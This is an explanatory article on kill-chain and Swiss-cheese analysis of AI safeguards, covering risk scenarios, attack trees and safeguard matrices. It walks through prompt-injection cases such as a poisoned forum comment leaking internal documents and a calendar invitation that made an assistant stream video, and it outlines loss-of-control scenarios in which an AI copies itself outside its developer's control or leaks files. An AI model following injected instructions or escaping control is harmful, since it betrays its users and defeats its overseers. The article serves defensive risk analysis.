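# Kill-chain analysis of AI safeguards

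## Kill chains, Swiss cheese and layered safeguards

Kill-chain analysis of AI safeguards is a method for judging whether the protections around an AI system would prevent a catastrophe. The analyst picks one threat, such as a person who wants a chatbot's help in making a biological weapon, and lists in order the steps that person would have to complete before anyone came to harm. This list is called a kill chain. The analyst then matches each safeguard to the step it is meant to stop and looks for ways the attack could still succeed. In some threats, the attacker is the AI system itself, which might, for instance, copy itself to computers outside its developer's control.

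The method combines two older ideas. The first, the kill chain, began in air force targeting and came to AI through computer security. The second, asking how a whole set of safeguards could fail, comes from accident research, where the British psychologist James Reason pictured safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes in it. The two ideas describe different things but are easy to confuse because both involve a row of obstacles. An analyst who confuses them will misjudge how much protection there is.

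### The military kill chain

In military use the kill chain is the attacker's own procedure. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides it into six steps:

- find: detect something that may be a target;
- fix: confirm what it is and locate it precisely enough to strike;
- track: keep it under continuous watch;
- target: choose the effect and the weapon, check the legal and other restrictions, and get approval;
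- engage: order the strike and carry it out;
- assess: find out whether the strike had the intended effect.

Each step depends on the results of the earlier ones. If the crew loses track of a vehicle, it has to fix the position again and may have to find the vehicle again. But the steps can overlap in time. An armed drone that spots a target with its own sensors may find and fix it at almost the same moment, and the U.S. Air Force advises staff to work on several steps in parallel when a target will soon be gone. A kill chain also doesn't have to end in killing, since the same six steps cover airdrops and information operations.

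The list grew out of a prediction by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. In October 1996 he said that within the first quarter of the next century a military would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the planet. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000), his sentence became an unofficial slogan, and "engage" and "assess" were added later. The same article describes how the chain worked over Kosovo. A U-2 reconnaissance aircraft on its way to one target would turn aside to photograph another. Its images went to California for analysis and then to an operations centre in Vicenza, Italy, where staff decided whether to strike and passed the data to aircraft already in the air. At its fastest this took about 12 minutes, and General John Jumper, the head of Air Combat Command, wanted it to take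 less than ten.

Jumper looked at the chain from the side of the attacker, who can lose time or the target at any link. Each link also gives the people being targeted a chance to escape.

### Lockheed Martin's intrusion kill chain

Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, took the view from the other end. They worked at the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, and the intruders who worried them were "advanced persistent threats": trained and well-funded groups that spend years breaking into networks for military or economic secrets. Antivirus software and routine patching did little against such groups, who often exploited flaws that nobody had yet patched. Other analysts had already written out an enemy's operation as a sequence. The paper cites work on roadside bombs that ran from the bombers' funding to the attack, and a US Army account of terrorist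 planning in seven steps. Hutchins and his co-authors did the same for network intrusions and matched defensive measures to each step. Their chain runs as follows:

1. Reconnaissance: the intruders research and choose their targets, for instance by collecting staff email addresses from conference websites.
2. Weaponization: they combine a remote-access program with code that exploits a flaw, and hide both in an ordinary-looking file.
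3. Delivery: they get the file to the target, most often by email attachment, website or USB stick.
4. Exploitation: the hidden code runs, either through a software flaw or because a user falls for a trick.
5. Installation: the remote-access program establishes itself on the machine so that the intruders can return.
6. Command and control: the machine connects to a server that the intruders run, which gives them live access.
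7. Actions on objectives: they do what they came to do, which is usually to copy data out.

The intruders get what they want only at the seventh step, so the defender has six earlier chances to stop them. Hutchins and colleagues drew their best-known claim from this, that "just one mitigation breaks the chain and thwarts the adversary". On their account, the attacker has no built-in advantage, because he must be right at every step. This contradicts a familiar saying in computer security that the defender must be right every time and the attacker only once.

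To apply the claim, they drew up a grid. Its rows are the seven steps, and its columns are six things a defender can do to an attack, taken from US military doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation step, for example, monitoring software on the machine can detect the hidden code, a patch can deny it the flaw it needs, and a memory protection feature can disrupt it once it starts. An empty row would show a step at which the defender can do nothing.

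The paper's example follows one group through three attempts. In December the defenders block the delivery, examine what they caught and find an exploit they hadn't seen before. In March the group returns with the same exploit but new packaging and a new means of delivery, which get past the defences at those two steps. The attempt still fails because a defence at another step works. By June the defenders have updated their measures from weaponization through to command and control. The example is constructed, so it proves little about how often this happens, but it illustrates the paper's premise that intruders reuse tools because new ones cost money. A defender who reconstructs the whole of a failed attack, including the steps that would have followed detection, can force the group to change everything before it tries again.

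The claim holds for a single attempt, because stopping a necessary step ends that attempt. But real measures stop only some attempts, and a persistent group will keep trying until one gets past. A defender therefore has reason to use more than one measure at an important step.

### Defence in depth and Reason's model

Defence in depth means using several layers of safeguards, so that the failure of one does not cause the harm. The term comes from military strategy, and nuclear engineers made the idea a principle of reactor design. A reactor has equipment to cool it, automatic systems that act when pressure or temperature passes a threshold, and structures that confine any radioactive material that escapes. The chemical industry, aviation and computer security also adopted the principle.

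Layered safeguards work well enough that it is puzzling how a system with many of them ever has a disaster. Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, studied several disasters from the 1980s, including the Bhopal chemical leak, the Challenger and Chernobyl explosions, and the capsizing of the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise at Zeebrugge. Most of the systems had elaborate safety devices. Each disaster resulted from a combination of causes, all necessary and none sufficient alone, and many of these had been present long before anything visibly went wrong.

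Reason sorted the human causes into two kinds. Active failures are errors and rule-breaking by people in direct contact with the system, such as pilots, train drivers and control room staff, and they do damage at once. Latent failures are earlier decisions by designers, managers, regulators or maintenance staff, whose effects lie dormant until something else triggers them. The Herald's crew left harbour with the bow doors open, which was an active failure. Latent failures had left the crew overworked, undermanned and under strong pressure from management to keep to the docking schedule at Dover.

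Reason cited as evidence an analysis of 180 nuclear industry event reports from 1983 and 1984, which identified 387 root causes. At least 92% were human-made, counting faults in design and manufacture, but operators had initiated only about 8%. Most of the rest originated in maintenance or management decisions. These shares depend partly on how deeply investigators look. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) reports Reason's observation that almost any accident inquiry will find latent causes, and that a deeper inquiry will emphasize them more.

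Larouzee and Le Coze trace the Swiss cheese drawing to an evening in a pub in 1987, when John Wreathall, a nuclear engineer, sketched a row of overlapping planes on a paper napkin and Reason put holes in them. Most of the planes in this early version stood for senior decision makers, line management, working conditions and the work itself, and only the last stood for defences. Rob Lee suggested the Swiss cheese image in the early 1990s. Reason made it famous with an article for doctors, in which he simplified the drawing so that every slice was a defence.

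*Human error* (Reason, 2000) describes the slices as a mixture of engineered devices, people and procedures. Every slice has holes, and unlike the holes in real cheese, these keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice normally does no harm, but when the holes in many slices briefly line up, the hazard can reach the victim.

By then Reason was using the term latent *conditions*. Wreathall had advised the change because a reasonable decision can leave a weakness without being an error. In Reason's account, latent conditions can make mistakes more likely, through tiredness, understaffing or time pressure, and they can leave lasting holes in the defences, such as an alarm nobody trusts or a procedure nobody can follow. At Chernobyl, both the operators' actions and latent conditions contributed to the accident. The operators broke plant rules by switching off one safety system after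 another, but the plan for that night's test already required them to switch off the emergency core cooling.

Active failures and latent conditions call for different remedies. An organisation can look for latent conditions and correct them before an accident, but it cannot predict every slip its staff will make. If a reviewer at an AI company dismissed a genuine warning about a user, that would be an active failure. A decision the year before to employ one reviewer when the volume of warnings required ten would be a latent condition, which the company could have found by comparing the number of warnings with the number one reviewer can handle.

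Adding layers also has drawbacks. In the 1990 paper, Reason warned that elaborate defence in depth makes a system opaque to its operators, who end up watching a process they no longer closely control. He also expected complex systems to contain more latent failures, although simpler systems, with fewer defences, would need fewer failures to produce an accident. On this view, a new layer will usually be worth having, but somebody has to maintain it and notice when it stops working.

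### The layers around an AI system

Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, and his colleagues applied the Swiss cheese picture to AI in 2023. They used it in a discussion of how organisations avoid accidents, close to their accounts of Challenger and Chernobyl, and their point was that several layers can make up for one another's weaknesses. The International AI Safety Reports, reviews of the evidence that an international group of experts writes for governments, then took up the picture, and the 2026 edition uses it too. The slices that matter most for this kind of analysis are these:

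- Refusal training: the developer trains the model to decline harmful requests.
- Input and output classifiers: separate programs read the user's request or the model's answer and block it if it looks dangerous.
- Account vetting: the company checks who a customer is before it grants access, or before it grants access to riskier abilities.
- Usage monitoring: staff and automated tools search records of use for signs of misuse, including patterns that no single conversation would reveal, and close accounts.
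- Protection of model weights: security measures keep outsiders and dishonest staff from copying the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.
- Barriers outside the AI company: other organisations control things an attacker needs, as when firms that make DNA to order screen the orders for dangerous sequences.

Some of these layers stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then run the model on their own hardware, where the developer can neither vet nor monitor them, and users with some skill can train the refusals away. Screening of DNA orders still works.

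### Steps and layers together

A kill chain divides an attack into steps that the attacker must complete, and failure at any step ends the attempt. A layered model describes the safeguards instead, all of which must fail for the attack to succeed.

The kill-chain and Swiss cheese models are easy to confuse because both seem to favor the defender, but the first counts the steps an attacker must complete and the second counts the layers of defense. Suppose a company protects its chatbot with refusal training, an input classifier, an output classifier and usage monitoring. All four layers may guard the same step, getting the model's help, and an attacker who finds the same information in a library avoids them all. A long chain can also be poorly defended. An attack may need ten steps, eight of which have no safeguard, and at those eight the only obstacle is the attacker's own lack of skill,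 money or patience.

The two ideas fit together once the layers stand inside the steps. In a much simplified biological case the result looks like this:

```
STEP 1: get the model's help
    the attacker can explain what they need
    AND refusal training misses
    AND the classifiers miss
            |
            v
STEP 2: obtain the DNA
    the attacker can place a workable order
    AND the supplier's screening misses
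            |
            v
STEP 3: do the laboratory work
    the attacker has the skill and equipment
    (no safeguard layer at this step)
            |
            v
          HARM
```

The diagram is a kill chain when read from top to bottom. The lines within a step that end in "misses" are the slices of cheese. Each step is an AND gate, the engineering term for a point where every listed condition has to hold. The attacker gets through a step only if they can carry it out and every layer guarding it misses.

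People tend to leave out the first line of each step, but it needs particular care with AI because it can change during the attack. Advice that gets past the safeguards at step 1 may make the attacker more skilled at step 3, where there is no safeguard layer, so a miss at step 1 can matter more than the diagram suggests. This is called uplift, the increase in an attacker's chance of success, reach or speed due to AI.

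Reason's model also needs some adjustment before it fits an attack, because it describes accidents, in which nobody is trying to make the holes line up. An attacker looks for holes, tries again after a failure, and can tell others what worked. Latent conditions are also not confined to one layer. A company that cuts its safety staff may weaken its classifiers and its monitoring at the same time, and layers that look separate on paper would then fail together.

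Most threats also have more than one route from the first step to the harm. An attacker who cannot get past the chatbot's safeguards might steal the model's weights instead. Each route needs its own chain, and an OR gate joins the chains, meaning that completing any one of them is enough to cause the harm. Lockheed Martin's claim is therefore true of a single route, but it is true of the whole threat only if every route includes the step that the defender has stopped.

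## Defining the threat and writing out its steps

An analyst who wants to list an attacker's steps has to choose an attack first. The phrase "AI-assisted cyberattack" covers a swindler who sends fake invoices and a government that shuts down another country's power grid, and no single list of steps fits both. The analyst therefore starts with a scenario that settles five things:

- the actor: who, or what, carries out the attack;
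- the target: who suffers the harm;
- the means of attack, or "vector" in the security literature;
- the release condition: whether the developer keeps the model for internal use, offers it to vetted customers, opens it to anyone through a public interface, or publishes its weights;
- the harm that counts, and the unit for measuring it.

A complete scenario might describe a criminal group that uses ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, against small and medium-sized companies. The group has help from a model that anyone can use through a public interface. The harm counted is the money these companies lose in a year.

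### Fixing the scenario

The need to name the attacker is an old point in computer security. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, wrote that the word "security" is meaningless unless one also knows things like "Secure from whom?" or "Secure for how long?". Claims about an AI model's safeguards also need to name the attacker, because the same safeguards may stop a curious teenager but do nothing against an intelligence service.

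Murray and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, describe a systematic way to choose scenarios. They combine actors, targets and attack vectors from existing lists. The actors come from a five-grade scale by the research institute RAND, which runs from amateur hackers to the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The targets come from government lists of critical infrastructure, and the vectors from a study of real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. The lists yield 560 combinations, too many to model, so Murray and colleagues drop implausible ones, such as an amateur attacking a well-guarded defence site, and favour attacks that have often happened. They also keep scenarios in which AI would help attackers most, by making them more skilled, letting them attack more often, or enabling previously impossible attacks. Barrett and colleagues (2025),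 in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method and settled on nine scenarios after several rounds with four security experts.

Choosing attacks by past frequency works better for cybercrime than for biological attacks, which have very little history. It also favours familiar attacks, which is presumably why Murray and colleagues add some novel ones.

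The scenario needs to be precise because every number in the later risk estimate depends on it. Risk modelers usually estimate expected harm by multiplying the number of attempts in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the harm from one success. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compare the danger levels at which different AI companies promise extra safeguards. If the scenario has a gap, two people can give different answers simply because they are estimating different things.

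Suppose an analyst asks two experts how likely an attacker is to break into a company's network, without specifying the attacker. One expert pictures an amateur and says 2%, while the other pictures a state intelligence service and says 90%. The average, 46%, describes neither attacker. The same problem can arise when two scales use the same label for different attackers. RAND devised its scale for groups that attack AI companies to steal model weights, whereas Anterola and colleagues needed one for people who use AI against other victims. They changed the resources and abilities attached to each grade and renamed the grades so that readers wouldn't treat the two scales as equivalent.

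The steps depend on the means of attack. A criminal who floods a website with traffic until it fails never has to break in, so a chain for intrusions doesn't apply. Different steps can also be hard in different intrusions. Anterola and colleagues borrowed step probabilities that Barrett and colleagues had estimated for ransomware and applied them to an attack that takes over a company's whole network. In the ransomware scenario, AI helped attackers most with getting in and running their code. In tests of network takeover, AI models performed worst at spreading from machine to machine and copying data out. Anterola and colleagues therefore treat the borrowed figures as placeholders.

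The team represents the release condition by multiplying the harm due to AI by a factor. The factor is 1 for a model that the public can reach through an interface, less than 1 for restricted access, and can be more than 1 for open weights, which users can copy and build into automated tools. These factors are the team's own guesses, and a single factor doesn't show how the release condition changes the steps in the chain. An outsider who wants to use a company's internal model needs an extra step at the start, such as stealing the weights. If the company publishes the weights, the outsider no longer has to get past its classifiers. Because the steps differ, an analyst who considers two release conditions should write a separate chain for each.

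The unit of harm is easy to neglect. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, defines a catastrophic risk partly by a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars of damage. Anterola and colleagues' cyber estimate adds up a year of losses, most of them from many small frauds. The total can pass a billion dollars without any incident coming near the legal limit, and they warn readers about this mismatch. They measure harm from biological attacks in casualties, which avoids putting a price on a life.

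### Three kinds of actor

The choice of actor affects the chain more than any other choice. AI threats involve three kinds of actor, and each kind calls for a different first step and often different safeguards.

In *misuse*, a person who wants to do harm uses a model to help. Much of the chain happens where the AI company can't see it, because the person also has to buy things, practise skills and avoid the police. The natural baseline is the same person without AI, and the difference between the two is the uplift. Murray and colleagues therefore estimate the risk without AI first.

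In *hijacking*, an outsider takes control of someone else's AI application, such as an assistant that reads a user's email. The attacker usually does this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in text that the model will process. A language model receives its developer's instructions, the user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text, and it cannot reliably separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. The attacker may never open an account with the AI company, and the person using the application is often the victim. The attacker's gain depends on what the application can do, and might range from making a chatbot with no tools give false answers to making an assistant with access to a bank account send money.

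Misuse and hijacking can be hard to tell apart, since an attacker may also type hostile instructions directly into an application. The attacker's goal is a practical way to classify the attack. It belongs in a misuse chain if the attacker wants the model's knowledge, and in a hijacking chain if they want the application's access to data or tools.

In *loss of control*, the AI system itself takes the steps that lead to harm, even if no person intends it. The *Loss of Control Playbook* from the research organisation Apollo Research (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) traces such events either to misalignment, in which the system's goals differ from what its developers or users intended, or to a malfunction without such a difference. The comparison with a world without AI doesn't work here, because without the AI system there is no actor.

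A loss-of-control chain is also harder to write. Analysts can study how burglars and hackers work, but Stix and colleagues found no agreement on which abilities an AI system would need to escape human control, or how much of each. They propose starting from what the system's deployers can observe and change.

### Deployment context, affordances and permissions

Stix and colleagues group these things under three headings, with a checklist for each.

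The *deployment context* is where people use the system and what they use it for. A system that transcribes old documents in a military archive and one that helps select military targets are both used in a military environment but carry very different risks. Stix and colleagues call a context high-stakes if a malfunction could do severe damage and complexity or a lack of time to respond could let the damage spread. Their examples are critical infrastructure, military operations and AI research itself. The analyst should also ask which other systems a failure could spread to, and whether anyone should use AI for the task at all. Stix and colleagues would rule out direct control of nuclear weapons whatever the benefits.

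*Affordances* are the resources the system can use to affect the world, such as an internet connection, the ability to run code or a way to send instructions to other AI systems. *Permissions* are the actions that people authorise it to take with those resources. For example, a system might be able to read a social media site but lack permission to post there. The checklist covers whether the task requires each affordance or permission, what undesirable behaviour it would make possible, and whether the system could talk a user into granting more.

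The playbook works through the example of an assistant that manages a person's inbox. The proposed design lets it read, send and delete email, download attachments, see the calendar, use the internet and open the user's files. The assistant can answer email without the internet and archive messages instead of deleting them, so internet access and permission to delete can be removed immediately. File access is a harder case because the assistant could attach any file on the computer to an outgoing message. The user could limit it to one folder, approve each message before it is sent, or attach files by hand. Stix and colleagues also suggest letting the assistant see only which hours in the calendar are free.

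The analyst can turn these answers into a chain of steps. To leak a confidential file, the assistant has to open it, attach it to a message and send the message to someone who shouldn't have it. Limiting the assistant to one folder blocks the first step for every file outside that folder. Requiring approval adds a step, because the user must then approve the message without noticing the attachment. If the assistant lacks an affordance it needs, obtaining it becomes another step, perhaps by persuading the user or exploiting a software flaw. The analyst also has to check how a permission is enforced. A written instruction not to open other folders works only if the assistant follows it, whereas an operating system that refuses access doesn't rely on the assistant's cooperation.

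Stix and colleagues explicitly exclude hijacking from this example. An analyst would therefore examine the same assistant twice, once for a leak that begins with a malfunction and once for one that begins with a hostile email. The later steps would be much the same in both cases.

*Bow-tie diagrams*, which come from the chemical industry, extend a loss-of-control chain past the loss of control itself. They put one critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right, with safeguards on both sides. In an example from *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), the event is that humans lose effective control of a powerful AI agent. Testing for odd behaviour and limits on computing power are on the left, and shutdown plans and incident response are on the right. These entries are too broad to test as written, but the layout shows that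 losing control is a step on the way to harm and that people may still be able to act after it.

### Ready-made chains for AI threats

Few analysts write a kill chain from scratch. The Lockheed Martin chain covers ordinary network intrusions, and several organisations have written chains for AI. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has a fill-in template for students. Anterola and colleagues set out a chain for biological attacks. NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework* sets out a chain for hijacking, as does *The Promptware Kill Chain* by Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026). "Promptware" is their word for malicious software that consists of instructions to a language model.

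| Chain | Best suited to | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| BlueDot Impact's template | a first sketch of a threat, including one that future AI might make possible | capability emergence; access and weaponisation; initial breach; escalation cascade |
| Anterola and colleagues' biological chain | misuse, with the main barrier at each stage in brackets | ideation (information); acquisition (physical obstacles and screening); enhancement (tacit knowledge); formulation (tacit knowledge); delivery (physical and operational obstacles); evasion (institutions) |
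| NVIDIA's AI Kill Chain | hijacking, for a team that builds or defends an application | reconnaissance; poison; hijack; persist; impact; with a loop for attacks that spread |
| Brodt and colleagues' promptware chain | hijacking, for tracing how far an attack got | initial access; privilege escalation; reconnaissance; persistence; command and control; lateral movement; actions on objective |

BlueDot Impact's template starts earlier than the others. In the first phase, the student identifies the AI capability the attack requires, how far current systems are from it, and what warning signs would show it emerging. The second phase covers how the attacker gets the capability, for instance from an open model or stolen weights, and how long preparation takes. The third covers the attacker's first foothold and whether anyone would notice it. In the last phase, the student explains how the damage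 spreads and when it becomes unstoppable, and must "List 3 defences that should work but don't".

This last instruction is the most useful part of the template for testing safeguards, because the analyst has to name three safeguards and explain why each would fail, which is much harder than writing that an attacker "gets around the safeguards." The number three is arbitrary, though, and the wording presumes failure, so the answers are guesses until somebody tests them. The phases also need more work before anyone can attach a probability to them. Capability emergence is a condition that has to hold before the attack, not a step the attacker carries out, and an escalation cascade may contain a dozen separate steps. However, the template is the only one of the four that an analyst could easily adapt to loss of control.

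The biological chain builds on OpenAI's list of five stages, which Anterola and colleagues compared with accounts by biosecurity organisations. Its main use is to show where a model's help would make a difference. A chatbot can supply information, and lack of information is the main barrier at the first stage. It is less able to supply tacit knowledge, which is skill that comes from practice and is hard to put into words, and it cannot supply equipment. So a model could make a would-be attacker much better at planning without making the whole attack much more likely.

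Anterola and colleagues warn that this reassurance may not last, because specialised biological software and automated laboratories can lower barriers that chatbots do not. Existing tests also concentrate on the information stage and parts of enhancement. There is no agreed test of AI's contribution to formulation and delivery, which the researchers consider potentially the most consequential stages. An analyst can use the chain to identify stages that lack evidence, but has to get that evidence elsewhere.

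NVIDIA's kill chain covers attacks on AI applications and excludes attackers who merely use AI. Its example is a program that answers questions using a company's document store. An attacker posts a comment with hidden instructions on a public forum, and the program adds the comment to the store. When another user asks about a related subject, the program retrieves the comment, the model follows the instructions, and internal documents leak through the user's browser. The comment stays in the store until someone removes it, so the attacker needs no extra step to persist. NVIDIA suggests defences for each stage, such as cleaning public content before storing it or having the model process outside text and internal documents separately. The chain's loop applies to more autonomous systems, where an attacker can use one success to poison more data or change the system's goals.

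The promptware chain makes finer distinctions, separating prompt injection, which delivers the attacker's instructions to the model, from jailbreaking, which gets the model to do something its training or its developer's instructions would have led it to refuse. Brodt and colleagues treat jailbreaking as a separate step because an attacker doesn't always need it. If the hidden instructions ask for something ordinary, such as sending an email, the model may comply without being jailbroken.

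The two hijacking chains place reconnaissance at different stages. In NVIDIA's chain, the attacker studies the application from outside before breaking in. In the promptware chain, hidden instructions get the model to reveal which tools and data it can reach after the break-in. Both can happen in one attack, and they leave different traces. An analyst who uses only the promptware chain could overlook the weeks of outside probing, when the company might have noticed the attacker.

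Few attacks go through all seven promptware steps. In a shorter article, also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) describe an experiment in which researchers hid instructions in the title of a calendar invitation. When the user asked Google's assistant about upcoming meetings, it opened Zoom and streamed video of the user without their knowledge. The attack involved neither reconnaissance nor command and control. The longer paper reviews 36 studies and incidents. At least 21 attacks crossed four or more stages according to its abstract, but at least 15 according to its introduction. Brodt and colleagues accept that many attacks use only part of the chain, and they offer it as an aid to thinking, with stages that attackers may skip or merge.

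Both groups conclude that defenders should assume prompt injection will sometimes work. Schneier and colleagues believe it can't be fixed in current language models, so they tell defenders to concentrate on the later steps, for example by limiting what an assistant can do. A company that only filters hostile text is defending only the step where it is least likely to succeed.

### How fine the steps should be

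Analysts still need to fit a ready-made chain to the scenario. "Break into the network" could be one step or thirty, and the choice affects the result. Murray and colleagues give the most detailed advice on this choice. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, lists their work among the few publications that give the field its methods.

Dividing an attack into narrow steps makes each one easier for an expert to judge than a broad step that mixes many factors. It also shows more clearly how the attack works and where a safeguard would help. Tests of AI models tend to measure narrow skills, so their results are easier to match to narrow steps.

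But splitting a step can make an estimate worse. An expert who estimates whether a state's hackers would get into a network draws on a general sense of how often they succeed, which includes methods nobody has thought to list. If the analyst divides the step into particular actions, the estimate leaves out any method missing from the list. Experts may also picture different methods when they answer the narrower questions. One might have a stolen password in mind at one step and another a software flaw at the next, and the combined answer would describe an attack that nobody would carry out. Every extra step also takes more of the experts' time.

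Murray and colleagues use a few rules of thumb to choose steps. They split a step until an expert can estimate it and until they have captured each way AI might change it. They stop splitting if good data exist on how often the whole step succeeds but not on how attackers manage it. They leave out steps that would help the attacker but aren't necessary, and steps that would count the same failure twice. They also avoid steps whose outcome would send the attacker down a different path, since a simple chain cannot represent the fork.

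Some steps in the ready-made chains break the rules against unnecessary steps and double counting. Command and control lets a promptware attacker change the instructions later, but Schneier and colleagues say that the attack doesn't strictly require it. An analyst who multiplies in a probability below 1 for this step will make the attack look less likely than it is. The evasion stage of the biological chain includes getting past the screening of DNA orders, which already appears as a barrier at acquisition, so a careless analyst will count the same safeguard twice. It also includes avoiding identification afterwards, which matters to the attacker but isn't necessary for the harm. Brodt and colleagues handle evasion better by discussing it within the steps where it occurs instead of giving it a separate step.

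Each step should have a clear test of success. For example, "the attacker's instructions are in the text that the model reads" is either true or false, whereas "the attacker prepares" is too vague to test.

### When attackers can substitute one way for another

In a chain, every step is assumed to be necessary, but the attacker may have several ways to complete a step. For example, an intruder might get into a company's network by tricking an employee or by exploiting a software flaw. A step like this is called an OR gate, because any one of the methods is enough. To find OR gates, the analyst can ask at each step whether an attacker whose expected method failed could still reach the next step.

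Suppose a step has two such ways and each has a 0.3 chance of success. The attacker fails only if both ways fail. Each fails with a chance of 0.7, so both fail with a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and the attacker gets through with a chance of 1 − 0.49 = 0.51. An analyst who thinks of only one way would write 0.3 and understate the risk. As the chance of completing a chain is the product of its step probabilities, the figure for the whole chain would also be too low, by the same proportion. With more ways the formula continues in the same manner:

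p(step) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

The formula assumes that the attacker can try every way and that failure at one does not change the chance of failure at another. Neither assumption is certain. The chance stays at 0.3 if the attacker has money for only one attempt, or if both ways always succeed or fail together, for example because they depend on the same skill. If the two never succeed in the same circumstances, the chance rises to 0.6. So 0.51 is a reasonable middle estimate for two separate ways, but the true figure could be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6.

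OR gates also change what a safeguard achieves. If the defender completely blocks one of the two routes, the attacker's chance of success at this step falls from 0.51 to 0.3. An analyst who had listed only the blocked route would report that the attack was now impossible.

Anterola and colleagues treat two of their six biological stages, acquisition and delivery, as OR gates, because attackers have more than one way to complete each. They point out that a single small probability at such a stage understates the risk. They also admit that experts may disagree about how many workable alternatives exist, and the answer probably depends on the actor, since an expert team may have alternatives that a novice couldn't use. An analyst who changes the actor in a scenario therefore has to check the gates again.

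The analyst can also make the opposite mistake and count alternative methods twice. If an expert's estimate of 0.3 already covers getting into the network by any method, putting it through an OR gate would count the alternatives again. The analyst has to tell each expert whether the question concerns one method or the whole step.

### From a chain to an attack tree

When several steps have alternatives, a single line of steps can't show the whole threat. Security analysts then draw an attack tree, a technique Schneier described in a 1999 article. They put the attacker's goal at the top and list below it what the attacker needs to reach it, joined by an AND gate if every item is required or an OR gate if any one is enough. The analysts divide each item again until it is simple enough. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) gives the example of stealing a PIN, which a thief can do either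 through one action alone or by combining two others, intercepting transactions and exploiting weak encryption.

A tree for an outsider who wants a confidential file and tries to hijack the email assistant might look like this:

```
GOAL: a confidential file reaches the attacker
|
AND (all four steps are needed)
|
|-- STEP 1: hidden instructions reach the model
|        through an email
|        OR through a shared document
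|        OR through a calendar invitation
|
|-- STEP 2: the model follows the instructions
|
|-- STEP 3: the assistant opens the file
|
|-- STEP 4: the file leaves the computer
         as an email attachment
         OR through a website the assistant can reach
```

The first step has three alternatives and the last has two, so the tree contains 3 × 2 = 6 routes, each a separate kill chain. The drawing shows how many of them a safeguard would cut. A perfect filter on incoming email would leave four routes open. Taking away the assistant's internet access would leave three. Keeping the assistant out of the folder with the confidential file would close all six, because every route passes through step 3.

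A classic attack tree doesn't record the order of events, so the steps in the drawing are numbered. Order matters for safeguards that detect an attack, since a warning at step 1 leaves more time to react than a warning at step 4.

Writing six separate chains and combining their probabilities with the OR formula would overstate the risk, because the six routes share steps. A smaller attack with three steps shows why. The middle step has two alternatives, each with a 0.3 chance of success, and the other two steps each have a 0.5 chance. If the analyst keeps the alternatives inside the middle step, the attack succeeds with a chance of 0.5 × 0.51 × 0.5, or about 0.13. If the analyst writes two chains, each has a chance of 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, and the OR formula gives about 0.14. The second result is higher because the formula treats the chains as independent, as if the attacker got a new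 try at the shared steps for each one. The gap is small here, but it grows with the number of routes and the difficulty of the steps they share.

*MATRA* (2026) describes a procedure for drawing such trees for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks. The analyst puts one serious harm at the top and asks what an attacker would have to achieve to cause it, for instance both manipulating the model's behaviour and extracting data. The analyst then draws on public catalogues of attacks on language models to find techniques for each objective. Finally, the analyst traces how data flows through the application to work out where each technique could be used. This turns "prompt injection" into "prompt injection through an email to customer support", which a team can test. Starting from the most serious harms keeps the tree to a manageable size.

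Trees can also join scenarios that an analyst would otherwise treat separately. For example, stolen passwords cause harm on their own but can also be the first step of a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues currently add up the harm from each type of attack as if the types were separate, and say a mature model would need an attack tree or similar diagram to show how one type can lead to another. Even a large tree contains only the routes that somebody thought of, so if an attacker finds a fourth way to get instructions to the email assistant, the analyst will have to add a branch.

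## Matching safeguards to steps and testing each one

After listing the steps, the analyst matches each safeguard to the step it should stop, usually in a table, which makes it easy to spot steps with no safeguard. The table doesn't show whether a safeguard works, so the analyst also has to test each one.

### Lockheed Martin's grid applied to a hosted model

Hutchins and colleagues set the seven intrusion steps against six defensive verbs, from "detect" to "destroy", in a grid called a course-of-action matrix. They filled 22 of its 42 cells with common security tools. Command and control has the most entries, five, and the "destroy" column has none. They argued that a more complete grid makes a defender more resilient.

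Counting filled cells can overstate the protection, though. An entry under "detect" doesn't stop an attack unless someone acts on the warning, and Hutchins and colleagues used different symbols for detection and blocking in charting their example of three intrusion attempts. The same tool can also fill several cells. Software that monitors individual machines for intruders appears at both exploitation and installation, so if it stops working, the defender loses both cells.

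The same six verbs apply to a company that hosts an AI model. It can deny a request by refusing it, disrupt an answer by cutting it off partway, and degrade an attack by limiting each customer's daily requests. Deception is harder to justify, because innocent users whom the company suspects by mistake would also get false answers. Only the police, if anyone, should destroy an attacker's equipment.

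The table below is for a hypothetical company with a public chatbot. The attacker is a person with little training who wants help making a biological weapon. The table omits the degrade, deceive and destroy columns because the company has nothing to enter in them, and it adds a column for what each safeguard relies on.

| Step | Detect | Deny or disrupt | What the safeguards rely on |
|---|---|---|---|
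| 1. Open an account | none | identity check | the applicant's documents |
| 2. Get the model's help | usage monitor | refusal training; output classifier; account suspension | refusal training: the model itself; the other three: the classifier's danger score |
| 3. Obtain the DNA | supplier screens the order | supplier refuses the order | the sequence in the order |
| 4. Do the laboratory work | none | none | nothing |

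Step 4 still has no safeguard. Writing "law enforcement" in the empty cells would require some reason to think the police would notice a person working in a private laboratory.

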